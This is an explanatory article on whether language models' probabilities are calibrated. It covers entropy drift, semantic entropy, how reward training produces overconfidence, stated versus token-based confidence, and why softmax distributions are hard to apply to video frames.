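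A variant of this check examines the text a model generates. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared a model's log loss on human text with its entropy while it continues its own output. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but its entropy in its own long generations corresponded to 61.2 equally likely options. The paper also proved that a model with very accurate next-token predictions can still drift in this way, because small errors build up when each output becomes part of the next input.

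In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) repeated the comparison with base models of up to about 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. At each step, the researchers compared the average entropy with the log loss at the same position in the human original. The log loss stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy rose. The gap between the two grew about as much in larger models as in smaller ones on the two prose datasets, but moderately less in larger models on code.

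Cao and colleagues suspect that rare tokens are responsible. A model must give some probability to many tokens it has hardly seen, and when it generates one, the unfamiliar context makes its later predictions worse. More training data makes some of these tokens familiar but also introduces new rare ones.

The second check on the whole distribution is to fit a recalibration map, a function that takes the model's probabilities, but not the text, and outputs corrected ones. Temperature scaling is the simplest example. Researchers fit the map on some texts and measure how much it reduces log loss on others. If the model is fully calibrated, no map can reduce log loss on average. For the model that assigns 90% when the true probability is 70%, the right map reduces it by 0.22 bits.

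Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried three kinds of map on 45 public models: a temperature, a separate scale and offset for each token, and a small neural network. None reduced the log loss by more than 0.34%. But the reduction is only a lower bound on the calibration error, because a better map might have reduced the loss further. Good maps are hard to find when the vocabulary is large. An earlier version of their neural network map increased the held-out log loss for four of seven Pythia models.

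### Comparison with the words people choose

Ordinary text shows only one continuation of each context, although the writer could have chosen others. One can instead ask many people to continue the same text and compare their answers with the model's probabilities. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, did this with the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people supplied the next word for each of 2,687 contexts from English passages. They sampled words from each model and measured the total variation distance to the human answers:

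TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Since people's answers vary, the researchers also split them into two groups and measured the distance between those. They calculated the ECE too, taking the word in the original passage as the right answer:

| | Average distance to human answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Second group of people | 0.42 | 0.11 |
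| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM (176 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.76 | 0.45 |

GPT-2 and BLOOM were better calibrated than people by ECE, although their word choices were much further from those of the first group. To see how, suppose 40% of people continue a text with "kitchen", 30% with "garden" and 30% with "house". If a model gives "kitchen" 40% and spreads the other 60% over words nobody chose, its distance from people's choices is 0.6. But its ECE is zero if writers also use "kitchen" 40% of the time, because its confidence of 40% is then correct.

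The mismatch was largest in contexts that allow many continuations. Ilia and Aziz estimated that reaching the level of agreement between people would require replacing about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones. Further training on Provo passages didn't help, so an unfamiliar style of text was probably not the main cause of the mismatch.

Forty answers are a coarse standard, though, because a word that 1% of people would choose is missing from two thirds of such samples. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) studied why language models' probabilities are better than human guesses at predicting the effort of reading a word. It found evidence that the low resolution of human samples is one reason, and that models are better at assigning probabilities to infrequent words. Part of the distance between models and people therefore reflects the small samples. The distance of 0.42 between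 two groups of people gives an idea of how large that part is, but the models' scores still include it.

Later work suggests that models can learn much of the variety in human answers. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) trained two models on all the human answers to each context instead of a single continuation. On new passages, the distance for GPT-2 fell from 0.61 to 0.55. For a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, it fell from 0.81 to 0.50, close to the 0.44 between groups of people. Training on the original passages alone again changed little. But after training on the human answers, Mistral was less accurate on factual questions with one right answer.

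For longer texts, exact matches are too rare to count, so researchers compare features of the writing. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) did this for creative writing and found that models differed from people more in meaning than in grammar or vocabulary. It is still unclear what brings a model closer to people without special training, but *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) lists architecture, size and the ability to memorise text as possibilities.

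## Are the probabilities of current language models calibrated?

When a base model predicts ordinary text, the probabilities it gives to next tokens are on average within one or two percentage points of how often those tokens appear. Its probabilities for answers to questions are often calibrated too, but later training on preferences or rewards tends to make models overconfident. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because anyone can read their token probabilities. Developers of closed models often keep these private, so outsiders must estimate them by sampling.

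### Next tokens in base models

In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues published the expected calibration error (ECE) of 23 base models. Each model made about 90,000 next-token predictions on 96 web texts. The researchers took the texts from an August 2026 crawl to reduce overlap with the training data.

| Family | Models | Parameters | ECE in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 14 million to 12 billion | 0.4–1.6 |
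| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.6–1.3 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 0.6 to 30 billion | 0.6–0.9 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model was slightly better calibrated than the smallest, with an expected calibration error (ECE) about 0.8 points lower, but the difference between the 14 and 72 billion parameter models was small enough to be noise.

The best evidence that the whole distribution is calibrated is that recalibration maps barely reduce log loss. Because good maps are hard to find for large vocabularies, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that predict one byte at a time, with only 256 possible outcomes. Even for these models, a flexible map removed less than 1% of the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid.

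Training a large network to minimise log loss should make its probabilities calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident in a group of predictions but right only 60% of the time. If it lowered its confidence to 60% and scaled up the other probabilities to match, it would reduce its log loss by about 0.03 bits per prediction. This correction requires only the model's own probabilities, so the network should learn to make it.

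Image classifiers also train on log loss, but Guo and colleagues found that many are overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate, so they often keep training while the held-out log loss gets worse.

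### How much ignorance an ensemble can detect

Even a calibrated model has epistemic uncertainty, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how much of it an ensemble can detect. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, in their study mostly with the same data and different random seeds. When the models disagree, at least some must be wrong.

Suppose two models give the token that came next probabilities of 80% and 20%. Their losses are 0.32 and 2.32 bits, or 1.32 on average. If one averages their predictions, the token gets 50% and the loss is 1 bit. The gain of 0.32 bits is epistemic uncertainty that the disagreement has made visible. (The study mostly averages log-probabilities instead, with similar results.)

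In ensembles of public models, disagreement between members made up only about 5–15% of the estimated epistemic uncertainty. The rest consists of errors that the members share, for example because they are all too small. Shared errors shrink faster than disagreement as models grow, so disagreement makes up a larger share of the uncertainty in larger models. In the Delphi family, this share rose from 9% at 447 million parameters to 14% at 9.7 billion.

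These percentages depend on an estimate of how well a perfect predictor would do. With the estimate at the other end of the range the researchers considered plausible, the 14% would be about 9%. Ensembles whose models share the first half of their training and then continue separately take less compute to train, but they detect even less because they lose roughly 63% of the disagreement between fully independent models. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a model has little left to learn, even when its token probabilities are calibrated.

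### From tokens to answers

A model's token probabilities may be perfectly calibrated as predictions of wording and still not directly show how confident the model is in its answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" with 40% probability, "It's Paris" with 30% and "The capital of France is Paris" with 20%. The remaining 10% goes to answers that name other cities. The first token is "Paris" only 40% of the time, but the model names Paris 90% of the time.

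The way probability is split between wordings can also change with the prompt. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example. After one prompt, the model assigns 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation". After an equivalent prompt, it assigns them 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of their shared meaning remains 60%.

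To estimate the probability of a meaning, researchers sample answers and group them. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is the best-known measure of this kind. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it in three steps: sample several answers to the same question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, a group's probability is its share of the answers:

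H = −Σ (n_k / K) log₂ (n_k / K)

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k and K is the total. A second model usually groups the answers by checking whether two answers imply each other. For example, "It's in Paris" and "Paris" imply each other as answers to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", so they belong to the same group. "It's in Paris" also implies "It's in France", but not the other way round, so these two belong to different groups.

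If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten were worded differently, counting each wording as a separate outcome would give an entropy of 3.32 bits.

Semantic entropy is low when a model's answers agree and high when the model switches between incompatible answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats high semantic entropy as a warning sign of invented facts. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. The measure also depends on the number of samples. With ten samples, there is a 60% chance of missing an answer that has a probability of 5%. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) focuses on estimating semantic entropy from few samples.

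### Why answers can be calibrated too

Semantic entropy is not a probability of being right, so we can't directly check whether it is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues instead use the probability of the most likely group, which they call semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the most likely answer is right 70% of the time.

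They prove that this is equivalent to a form of local loss optimality, which means that no correction from a certain family can reduce the model's log loss. These corrections depend only on the semantic confidence c. They multiply the probability of every text in the top group by e^τ, where τ can differ for each level of confidence, and then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to one. If the top group is right for a fraction a of the questions with confidence c, the average log loss on those questions changes by

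ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

At τ = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. A slightly negative τ therefore reduces the loss if the model is overconfident (c > a), and a slightly positive τ reduces it if the model is underconfident (c < a). If c equals a, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, the loss is lowest at τ = 0. For a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the best τ is −0.44. It multiplies the probability of every "Paris" text by 0.64 before rescaling, which lowers the confidence to 60% without changing the relative probabilities of the different wordings.

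The equivalence doesn't guarantee that training finds these corrections. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make all answers that mean Paris less likely, including "It's Paris", it has to change the probabilities of the first token. This requires estimating how likely it is to end up naming Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such an estimate at every step, a small extra computation is enough to make the correction. They assume, but don't prove, that base models learn all the corrections that are easy for them.

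According to the theory, a base model should be semantically calibrated when it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, even if it can't identify the correct one. This applies only to the confidence in the top answer, because calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers would require too many different corrections.

### What 650 evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word, in a sentence or, for maths, with a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer).

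For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group matched the reference answer. They measured calibration with a version of SmoothECE in over 650 evaluations.

| Model | Direct answers | Chain of thought on maths |
|---|---|---|
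| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models were calibrated whether they answered in a word or in a sentence, and models with under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones. (Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size.)

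The researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which kind of post-training harms calibration. The first was the base model, and the second had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers with the usual log loss. The second model's calibration stayed closer to the base model's. The third had also undergone direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since only the third had trained on something other than log loss.

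Chain-of-thought answers come out underconfident because the test grades only the most common answer and uses the share of solutions that reach it as the confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread over many wrong ones. The confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is right. If most problems look like this, accuracy is close to 100% and the model is underconfident by about 40 points. The 60% would still be a good estimate of the chance that a single solution, picked at random, is right.

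The theory predicts that calibration can fail here, but not the direction of the error. Before a model reasons through a hard problem, it usually can't predict which answer it will reach. The same base models were calibrated on maths problems when they had to answer immediately.

The researchers also tested the explanation directly by adding small sets of weights to five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained these weights to predict, from the question alone, how the original model's answers to GSM8K problems would be distributed. Where the predictions were accurate, the original model was also well calibrated. The predictions were poor for chain-of-thought answers, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

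The evidence covers only four datasets, and each confidence is estimated from 50 samples, so a true share of 70% would typically be measured as somewhere between 64% and 76%. But the pattern held across four model families.

### Why rewards concentrate probability

Post-training also worsens calibration on multiple-choice tests, where a single token contains the whole answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge with four options per question. The tuned models, used with the usual chat format, had a higher average accuracy than the base models (73% versus 68%) but also a higher average ECE (0.22 versus 0.06). Without the chat format, the tuned models still had an average ECE of 0.19, so most of the increase in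 ECE came from the training itself.

Training a language model with rewards for right answers encourages overconfidence. Such a reward works like the improper scoring rule in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened. Under both, always choosing the most likely answer gives the highest score on average.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse problems whose answers a program can check, so the expected reward is the total probability of correct responses. They conclude that without entropy regularisation, an extra term that favours spread-out distributions, any optimum puts all the probability on one correct response. This is slightly too strong, because an even split between two correct responses earns the same reward. But every optimum gives wrong answers a probability of zero, so the model's confidence in its final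 answer is still 100%.

That confidence would be justified on the training problems, but not always on new ones. Ma and colleagues argue that a slight change in the input changes a model's logits only gradually but can change the right answer abruptly, in which case the model still assigns high probability to an answer that is now wrong.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already gone through post-training, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This common method samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's average confidence, based on its token probabilities, rose from 0.88 to 0.98. Over five maths benchmarks, its accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.25 because the model was right more often. In the groups of predictions where it was overconfident, however, the gap grew from 0.31 to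 0.36. (The paper's formula for this second measure could never exceed the ECE, so the published values presumably average over the overconfident groups only.)

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, saw the same in a smaller maths model, whose confidence rose close to 100% for both right and wrong solutions. They attribute this partly to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Their other explanation is that every token in a successful solution gets the same credit, including those that contributed nothing, and repeated updates keep raising the probabilities of the sampled tokens. This second explanation is more convincing, because clipping limits decreases in probability as well as increases.

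Developers can counteract this with a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually a Kullback-Leibler divergence with some weight β. The best possible policy then multiplies the original probability of each correct response by e^(1/β) and rescales. If correct responses start at 60% and β is 0.5, they end at 92% instead of 100%. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, measured the effect of such a penalty on Qwen2.5-3B, a base model that they trained with GRPO on maths:

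| | Score on MATH (reasoning) | Score on TruthfulQA (facts) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| GRPO with penalty | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| GRPO without penalty | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The penalty preserved most of the calibration but halved the gain in reasoning. Li and colleagues report that a modified penalty, which limits how much the model is penalized for making a token more likely, preserves both the calibration and the gain in reasoning.

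They also found that, without a penalty, a model that learned only from correct solutions became overconfident, while one that learned only from incorrect solutions became underconfident and had an even higher ECE (0.24 against 0.19). Rewards can thus distort probabilities in either direction, although overconfidence is more common.

### Is the probability of a string the right number?

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that much of this overconfidence is not a calibration failure but a "category error". In their view, the probability that a model generates a string is not the probability of the event that the string describes. They illustrate this with a biased coin. If it lands heads 70% of the time, the ideal probability of generating "heads" depends on the task:

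| Task | Ideal output |
|---|---|
| Continue a text about the coin | "Heads" as often as writers would put it there |
| Guess the next toss as accurately as possible | Always "heads" |
| Report the chance of heads | "70%" |

Text frequencies differ from event frequencies because people don't write about everything equally often. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Writers can also be wrong. If a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, a model that samples opinions in proportion will give that answer a tenth of the time.

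On this view, a model trained to give the best answer should put all its probability on that answer, however uncertain the model is. To find out the chance of an event, one should therefore have the model state it in its output, as a number or in words such as "probably". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction. In the abstract of their ICML conference version, they call it "the only theoretically sound method", although in their preprint they make an exception for methods that train a separate probability estimator.

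The two probabilities differ in the coin example, but they can also match. Wagner and Abend say this happens if the model's estimate is correct and the model samples answers in proportion to that estimate. The base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments seem to have come close. Their prompts contained questions followed by right answers, so the most plausible next text was also a right answer, and uncertainty about the text was uncertainty about the fact. This no longer holds when typical text differs from the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

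The argument against expecting calibration is stronger for models trained on rewards, because rewarding right answers does nothing to keep probabilities in line with how often the answers are right. Still, anyone who reads such a model's token probabilities as chances of being right will trust it too much. In practice, it matters whether the probabilities a model states in its answers are better calibrated.

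### How well stated confidence works

Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. They attribute this to the models' limited knowledge and reasoning, which developers can improve, and cite a 2023 study in which stated probabilities still beat token-based ones. Two of the 2026 papers found the opposite for models without special training. Ma and colleagues compared both kinds of confidence on their five maths benchmarks:

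| Qwen3-8B | ECE of token-based confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| After GRPO | 0.25 | 0.37 |

After GRPO, stated confidence was also barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six instruction-tuned models how likely a given answer to an MMLU question was to be correct. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61 when the models stated a percentage, 0.50 when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", and 0.29 when the researchers used the probability of the token "true". These errors look worse than they would in normal use, because the models had to rate all four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that always states 90% would have an error of 0.65 in this test, since only a quarter of the options are right.

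The stated numbers also depended on who seemed to have given the answer. When the prompt presented an answer as the model's own, the stated percentage was 18 points higher on average than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The difference was 27 points with phrases and 16 points with the probability of "true". The chance that an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gave it, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

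Training can improve stated confidence much more. In Ma and colleagues' own method, the model first solves a problem and then states its confidence. One reward applies only to the solution tokens and another only to the confidence tokens, so the two goals don't interfere. This lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.13, with about the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO. An earlier method that combined both goals in one reward reached 0.14, but its accuracy was about four points lower.

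The confidence reward used by Ma and colleagues penalises the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target. If the target is whether the solution was right (1 or 0), a model that succeeds 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it has an incentive to exaggerate. The researchers therefore combined this target with the success rate of the whole group of sampled solutions. In practice, exaggeration was less of a problem than this calculation suggests. Training with single outcomes alone gave an ECE of 0.14, better than the 0.21 with group success rates alone.

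Dixon agrees that the probabilities of words are not probabilities of events, but uses them as measurements to estimate event probabilities instead of asking the model to state them. The method adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning and then fits a correction on cases where a reference probability is known. In the clinical example, phrases that mean "urgent" have a total probability of 60%, which the correction might turn into a 51% probability that the case is urgent. In tests with two models, partly on professional market text, the corrected probabilities were more accurate than those the same models stated. They remained largely stable when the prompt was paraphrased, but still depended on the order of the evidence.

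This correction is arguably a separate probability estimator of the kind Wagner and Abend's preprint allows. It requires a list of possible states, fixed in advance, and enough cases with known probabilities to fit the correction. Stated probabilities need no such preparation, but they too become impractical when there are many possible outcomes. As Wagner and Abend note, a model can't list every story it might write and give the probability of each.

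## Why can the softmax not be applied directly to images and video?

The softmax needs a logit for every possible outcome, and nobody can list all the video frames that might come next. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ishan Misra made this point in a March 2021 Meta AI essay to explain why learning by predicting missing data had worked better for language than for images. They wrote that "we may never have techniques" to represent suitable probability distributions over frames. LeCun has since restated the argument more strongly and now advises researchers to give up probabilistic models.

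### The argument

The first difficulty is that the next frame of a video can depend on information the model doesn't have. LeCun's example in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese transcript of a keynote from September 2026, is a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame shows neither. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun describes a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction, let alone the value of every pixel as it falls. *Prediction Under Uncertainty with Error-Encoding Networks* (2017) says that a process can also be uncertain because it is too complex for the model.

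A good predictor must therefore allow for many different frames, but it has no list of them to score. If the model outputs a single frame, the usual training pushes it towards the average of all the possible frames, which is blurry. A larger network wouldn't help with the person outside the room, because the necessary information is not in the input.

The lecture slides *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025) call probabilistic models intractable in high-dimensional continuous domains. In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun described the possible futures as "basically an infinite list of possibilities". *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, puts it most bluntly, calling a distribution over words "easy" and one over all video frames "mathematically intractable". *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of an April lecture, advises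 abandoning probabilistic models.

The objection is only to a normalised distribution over raw frames, not to every way of representing several futures. LeCun's 2025 slides also describe a model with an extra, unobserved input whose different values produce different plausible futures, and state that such a model can quantify the uncertainty of an outcome.

Applying the softmax to images and video faces three obstacles: nobody can list the possible outcomes, nobody can compute the total by which their scores would have to be divided, and the density formulas with a known total are too simple to describe frames. These obstacles don't all have the same solution.

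### Counting the outcomes

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Light varies continuously, but image files usually store each number at one of 256 levels. The number of possible stored images is therefore finite, at 256^12,288 or about 10^29,592. This doesn't help, since no output layer could have that many logits. (The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.)

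Possible texts, like possible images, are too numerous to list, but language models can still assign each text a probability. A passage of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 versions. The chain rule splits the passage into 1,000 choices, each from the 50,000 tokens. The same method works for a stored image. A model can predict the image's first number with a softmax over 256 levels, then the second number given the first, and so on.

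| | Passage of 1,000 tokens | 64 × 64 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Choices to make | 1,000 | 12,288 |
| Options per choice | 50,000 | 256 |
| Possible outcomes | about 10^4,699 | about 10^29,592 |
| Probabilities to compute | 50 million | 3.1 million |

An image has vastly more possible versions than a passage of text, but predicting it one pixel value at a time takes fewer probabilities per step than predicting text one word at a time. So the number of possible frames alone can't be why the method fails. Meta AI's essay compares a single word with a whole frame, but the fair comparison is between a word and one pixel value, or between a passage and a frame.

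One remaining difficulty is that generating an image this way is slow. The model needs 12,288 sequential steps for one tiny frame, and about 295,000 for a second of video at 24 frames per second. A full high-definition frame has 6.2 million numbers, each of which needs its own step.

Errors can also build up, as they do in long generated texts. MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* describes the work of Vincent Sitzmann, who is outside LeCun's circle. He says that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, "quickly devolves into images that just look like noise" when it has to predict the next pixels. His group still uses next-token prediction but combines it with diffusion, a method that turns noise into images step by step.

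Pixels also lack a natural order. If a model generates a frame from the top left, it may have to fix whether the ball is there long before it generates the rest of the picture. To be correct, the probability it assigns at that point must account for all the frames that could follow from each choice. Language models face the same problem when the first word of an answer commits them to a conclusion, but sentences have an order in which people write and read them.

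Images and video also contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Suppose random camera noise contributes 2 bits of entropy to each of the 12,288 numbers, and a ball goes left or right with equal probability. The noise accounts for 24,576 bits of the log loss and the ball's direction for one. If a clue in the video reveals the direction, a model that learns to use it lowers its loss by only 0.004%. This is probably the strongest part of LeCun's case, but it concerns how the model uses its capacity and doesn't show that a distribution over frames cannot exist.

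Finally, the reply depends on pixel values having only 256 levels. The chain rule also holds for continuous quantities, such as a position or a voltage, but each factor is then a probability density, so the model still needs something to replace the softmax at every step.

### The total becomes an integral

A network could also score one complete frame at a time, without a list of all possible frames. Meta AI describes such a system, called an energy-based model. It takes a video clip x and a proposed next frame y and outputs a single number E(x, y), the energy, which is low if the frame is a good continuation and high if it is not.

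To get from energies to probabilities, LeCun's 2025 slides use the Gibbs-Boltzmann distribution:

p(y | x) = exp(−β E(x, y)) / ∫ exp(−β E(x, y′)) dy′

This is the softmax with −βE as the logit and an integral in place of the sum. The positive constant β acts like one divided by the temperature. Computing the numerator takes one run of the network, but the denominator is an integral over every possible frame.

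If y were one number between 0 and 1, a computer could evaluate the energy at 100 points and add up the areas of 100 thin strips. Two numbers would need a grid of 10,000 points, and 12,288 numbers would need 10^24,576. Even with only two points per number, the grid would have about 10^3,699 points. Picking random points doesn't work well either. Almost every random combination of pixel values looks like television static, so the samples would almost never hit the frames that contribute most to the integral.

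The integral may not even be finite. If y can be any number and the energy is zero everywhere, the exponential is 1 everywhere and the area under it is infinite. A softmax's sum is always finite because it adds up finitely many finite terms. *Learning Latent Energy-Based Models via Interacting Particle Langevin Dynamics* (2025) assumes that the integral is finite. This assumption is safe for pixel values within a fixed range, as long as the energy has a lower limit.

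Without the denominator, the model can still compare frames. With β = 1, a frame with an energy of 1 has e² ≈ 7.4 times the density of a frame with an energy of 3, just as differences between logits give ratios between token probabilities. This ratio is enough to choose the better of two proposed frames, but it doesn't show whether frames like the first one have 90% of the total probability or a billionth of it. The model therefore gives no probability whose calibration could be checked.

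Training requires the same integral, because the log loss for an observed frame is βE(x, y) plus the logarithm of the denominator. Minimising this loss lowers the energy of the real frame and raises the energy of the others. One way to approximate this is to raise the energy of only selected wrong frames. Meta AI's essay argues that no selection can cover all the ways images can differ from each other.

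Computing this integral exactly is therefore intractable for an arbitrary energy network, but some models can still give a normalised distribution over frames. The pixel-by-pixel model above avoids the large sum by building its distribution from 12,288 softmax layers. The outputs of each layer add up to one, so the total over all possible frames is also exactly one.

### Why squared error gives the average

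The simplest way to avoid all this is to predict a single frame and train the network with squared error. Let Y be the outcome, m its mean and a the prediction. Writing Y − a as (Y − m) + (m − a) and squaring gives

average of (Y − a)² = average of (Y − m)² + (m − a)²

The cross term, 2(m − a)(Y − m), averages to zero because Y − m does. The prediction doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when a = m. So the mean is the best prediction under squared error, whatever the distribution looks like.

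The mean minimizes the expected squared error, so the best guess for a ball that ends up at −1 or +1 with equal probability is 0, where it never goes. The squared error of a frame is the sum of the squared errors of its pixels, so the best prediction for each pixel is its own mean. If the ball has ten equally likely positions that don't overlap, the best frame shows ten balls, each with a tenth of the normal contrast. The further ahead a model predicts, the more futures it usually averages over, and the fainter moving objects become.

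With absolute error, the best prediction is the median instead of the mean, which helps only sometimes. If the ball goes right 60% of the time, the mean is 0.2 but the median is +1, which is a place where the ball can be. If left and right are equally likely, every prediction from −1 to +1 has the same average penalty of 1. In a video, the median can make objects disappear. If a white ball is equally likely to be in one of three separate places on a black background, each pixel is black at least two thirds of the time, so the median frame is all black.

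### The 2015 experiment on blurred frames

In *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) compared ways of training a network to predict the next video frame from the previous four. The network predicted a coarse 4 by 4 version of a small patch, then refined it in three steps to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained it on patches with enough movement from sports videos and tested it on 378 videos from UCF101, a separate collection of videos showing people performing everyday actions and sports.

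They tried two additions to the usual loss. A gradient loss compares the differences between neighbouring pixels in the predicted and real frames, so it penalises soft edges. Adversarial training adds a second network that learns to distinguish real continuations from generated ones, while the first learns to produce continuations that the second classifies as real. If the ball can go left or right, the second network can easily recognise a blend of both futures as generated, so only a frame that shows one of them can pass as real.

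The main measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic version of squared error in which higher is better. A score one decibel lower means about 26% more squared error. These are the results for the moving parts of the image:

| Method | Next frame (dB) | Frame after that (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 | 23.8 |
| Absolute error and gradient loss | 29.4 | 24.9 |
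| Adversarial and gradient loss | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| Copying the last frame | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Shifting pixels along their previous motion | 31.6 | 28.2 |

The network trained with squared error did worse than copying the last frame. The adversarial version did much better, but it had also received extra training on larger patches, so the comparison isn't entirely even. The adversarial version roughly matched the old method of continuing each pixel's motion. On close inspection, the researchers found that the old method bent lines and people's heads.

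Oddly, as Mathieu and colleagues noticed themselves, the network trained to minimise squared error scored worst on a measure based on squared error. Averaging over possible futures can't explain this, because the mean has the lowest expected squared error of all predictions. On whole images, where most of the picture stands still, the network scored 20.1 and copying scored 30.0, which corresponds to about a tenth of the network's squared error. The network evidently had not learned anything close to the true mean on these videos. The experiment shows that training on squared error produced poor frames, but it is weaker evidence that multiple futures were the cause.

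The sharper frames don't express uncertainty either, because the adversarial network outputs only one frame per clip. The researchers also tried giving it random noise as an extra input, which could have produced varied predictions, but they saw no difference and reported the results without it. If the ball was equally likely to go left or right, a sharp picture of it on the left doesn't show that it could have gone right, while a blurred picture at least hints at both.

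LeCun's slides from April 2026 still cite the paper to show that pixel-level prediction is blurry, which was a fair summary of the field in 2015. The blur comes from predicting the average of the possible futures. Diffusion video generators also work with pixels, but they have since produced sharp frames by drawing one possible future at random.

### Gaussian heads

A network can also output the parameters of a density instead of a single value. The last part of the network, which turns its final vector into a prediction, is called the output head, and the softmax layer of a language model is one example. A Gaussian head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a bell curve. Mathematicians know the area under every such curve, so normalising it takes no effort. The log loss, in natural logarithms, is

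−ln p(y) = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ + ½ ln 2π

If σ is fixed, only the squared error depends on the prediction. This is why Mathieu and colleagues write that training with squared error amounts to assuming Gaussian data. If the network also predicts σ, its output includes an estimate of how large the error is likely to be. This works well when the errors cluster around one value, as they often do in forecasts of tomorrow's temperature.

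For the ball that stops at −1 or +1, the bell curve with the lowest log loss has μ = 0 and σ = 1. This matches the spread of the outcomes, since the ball always stops one metre from the centre, but not their shape. The curve gives an 8% probability to the 20 centimetres around the centre, where the ball never stops, and only 5% to the 20 centimetres around each of the places where it does. Another 27% goes to positions further out, where the ball never stops either.

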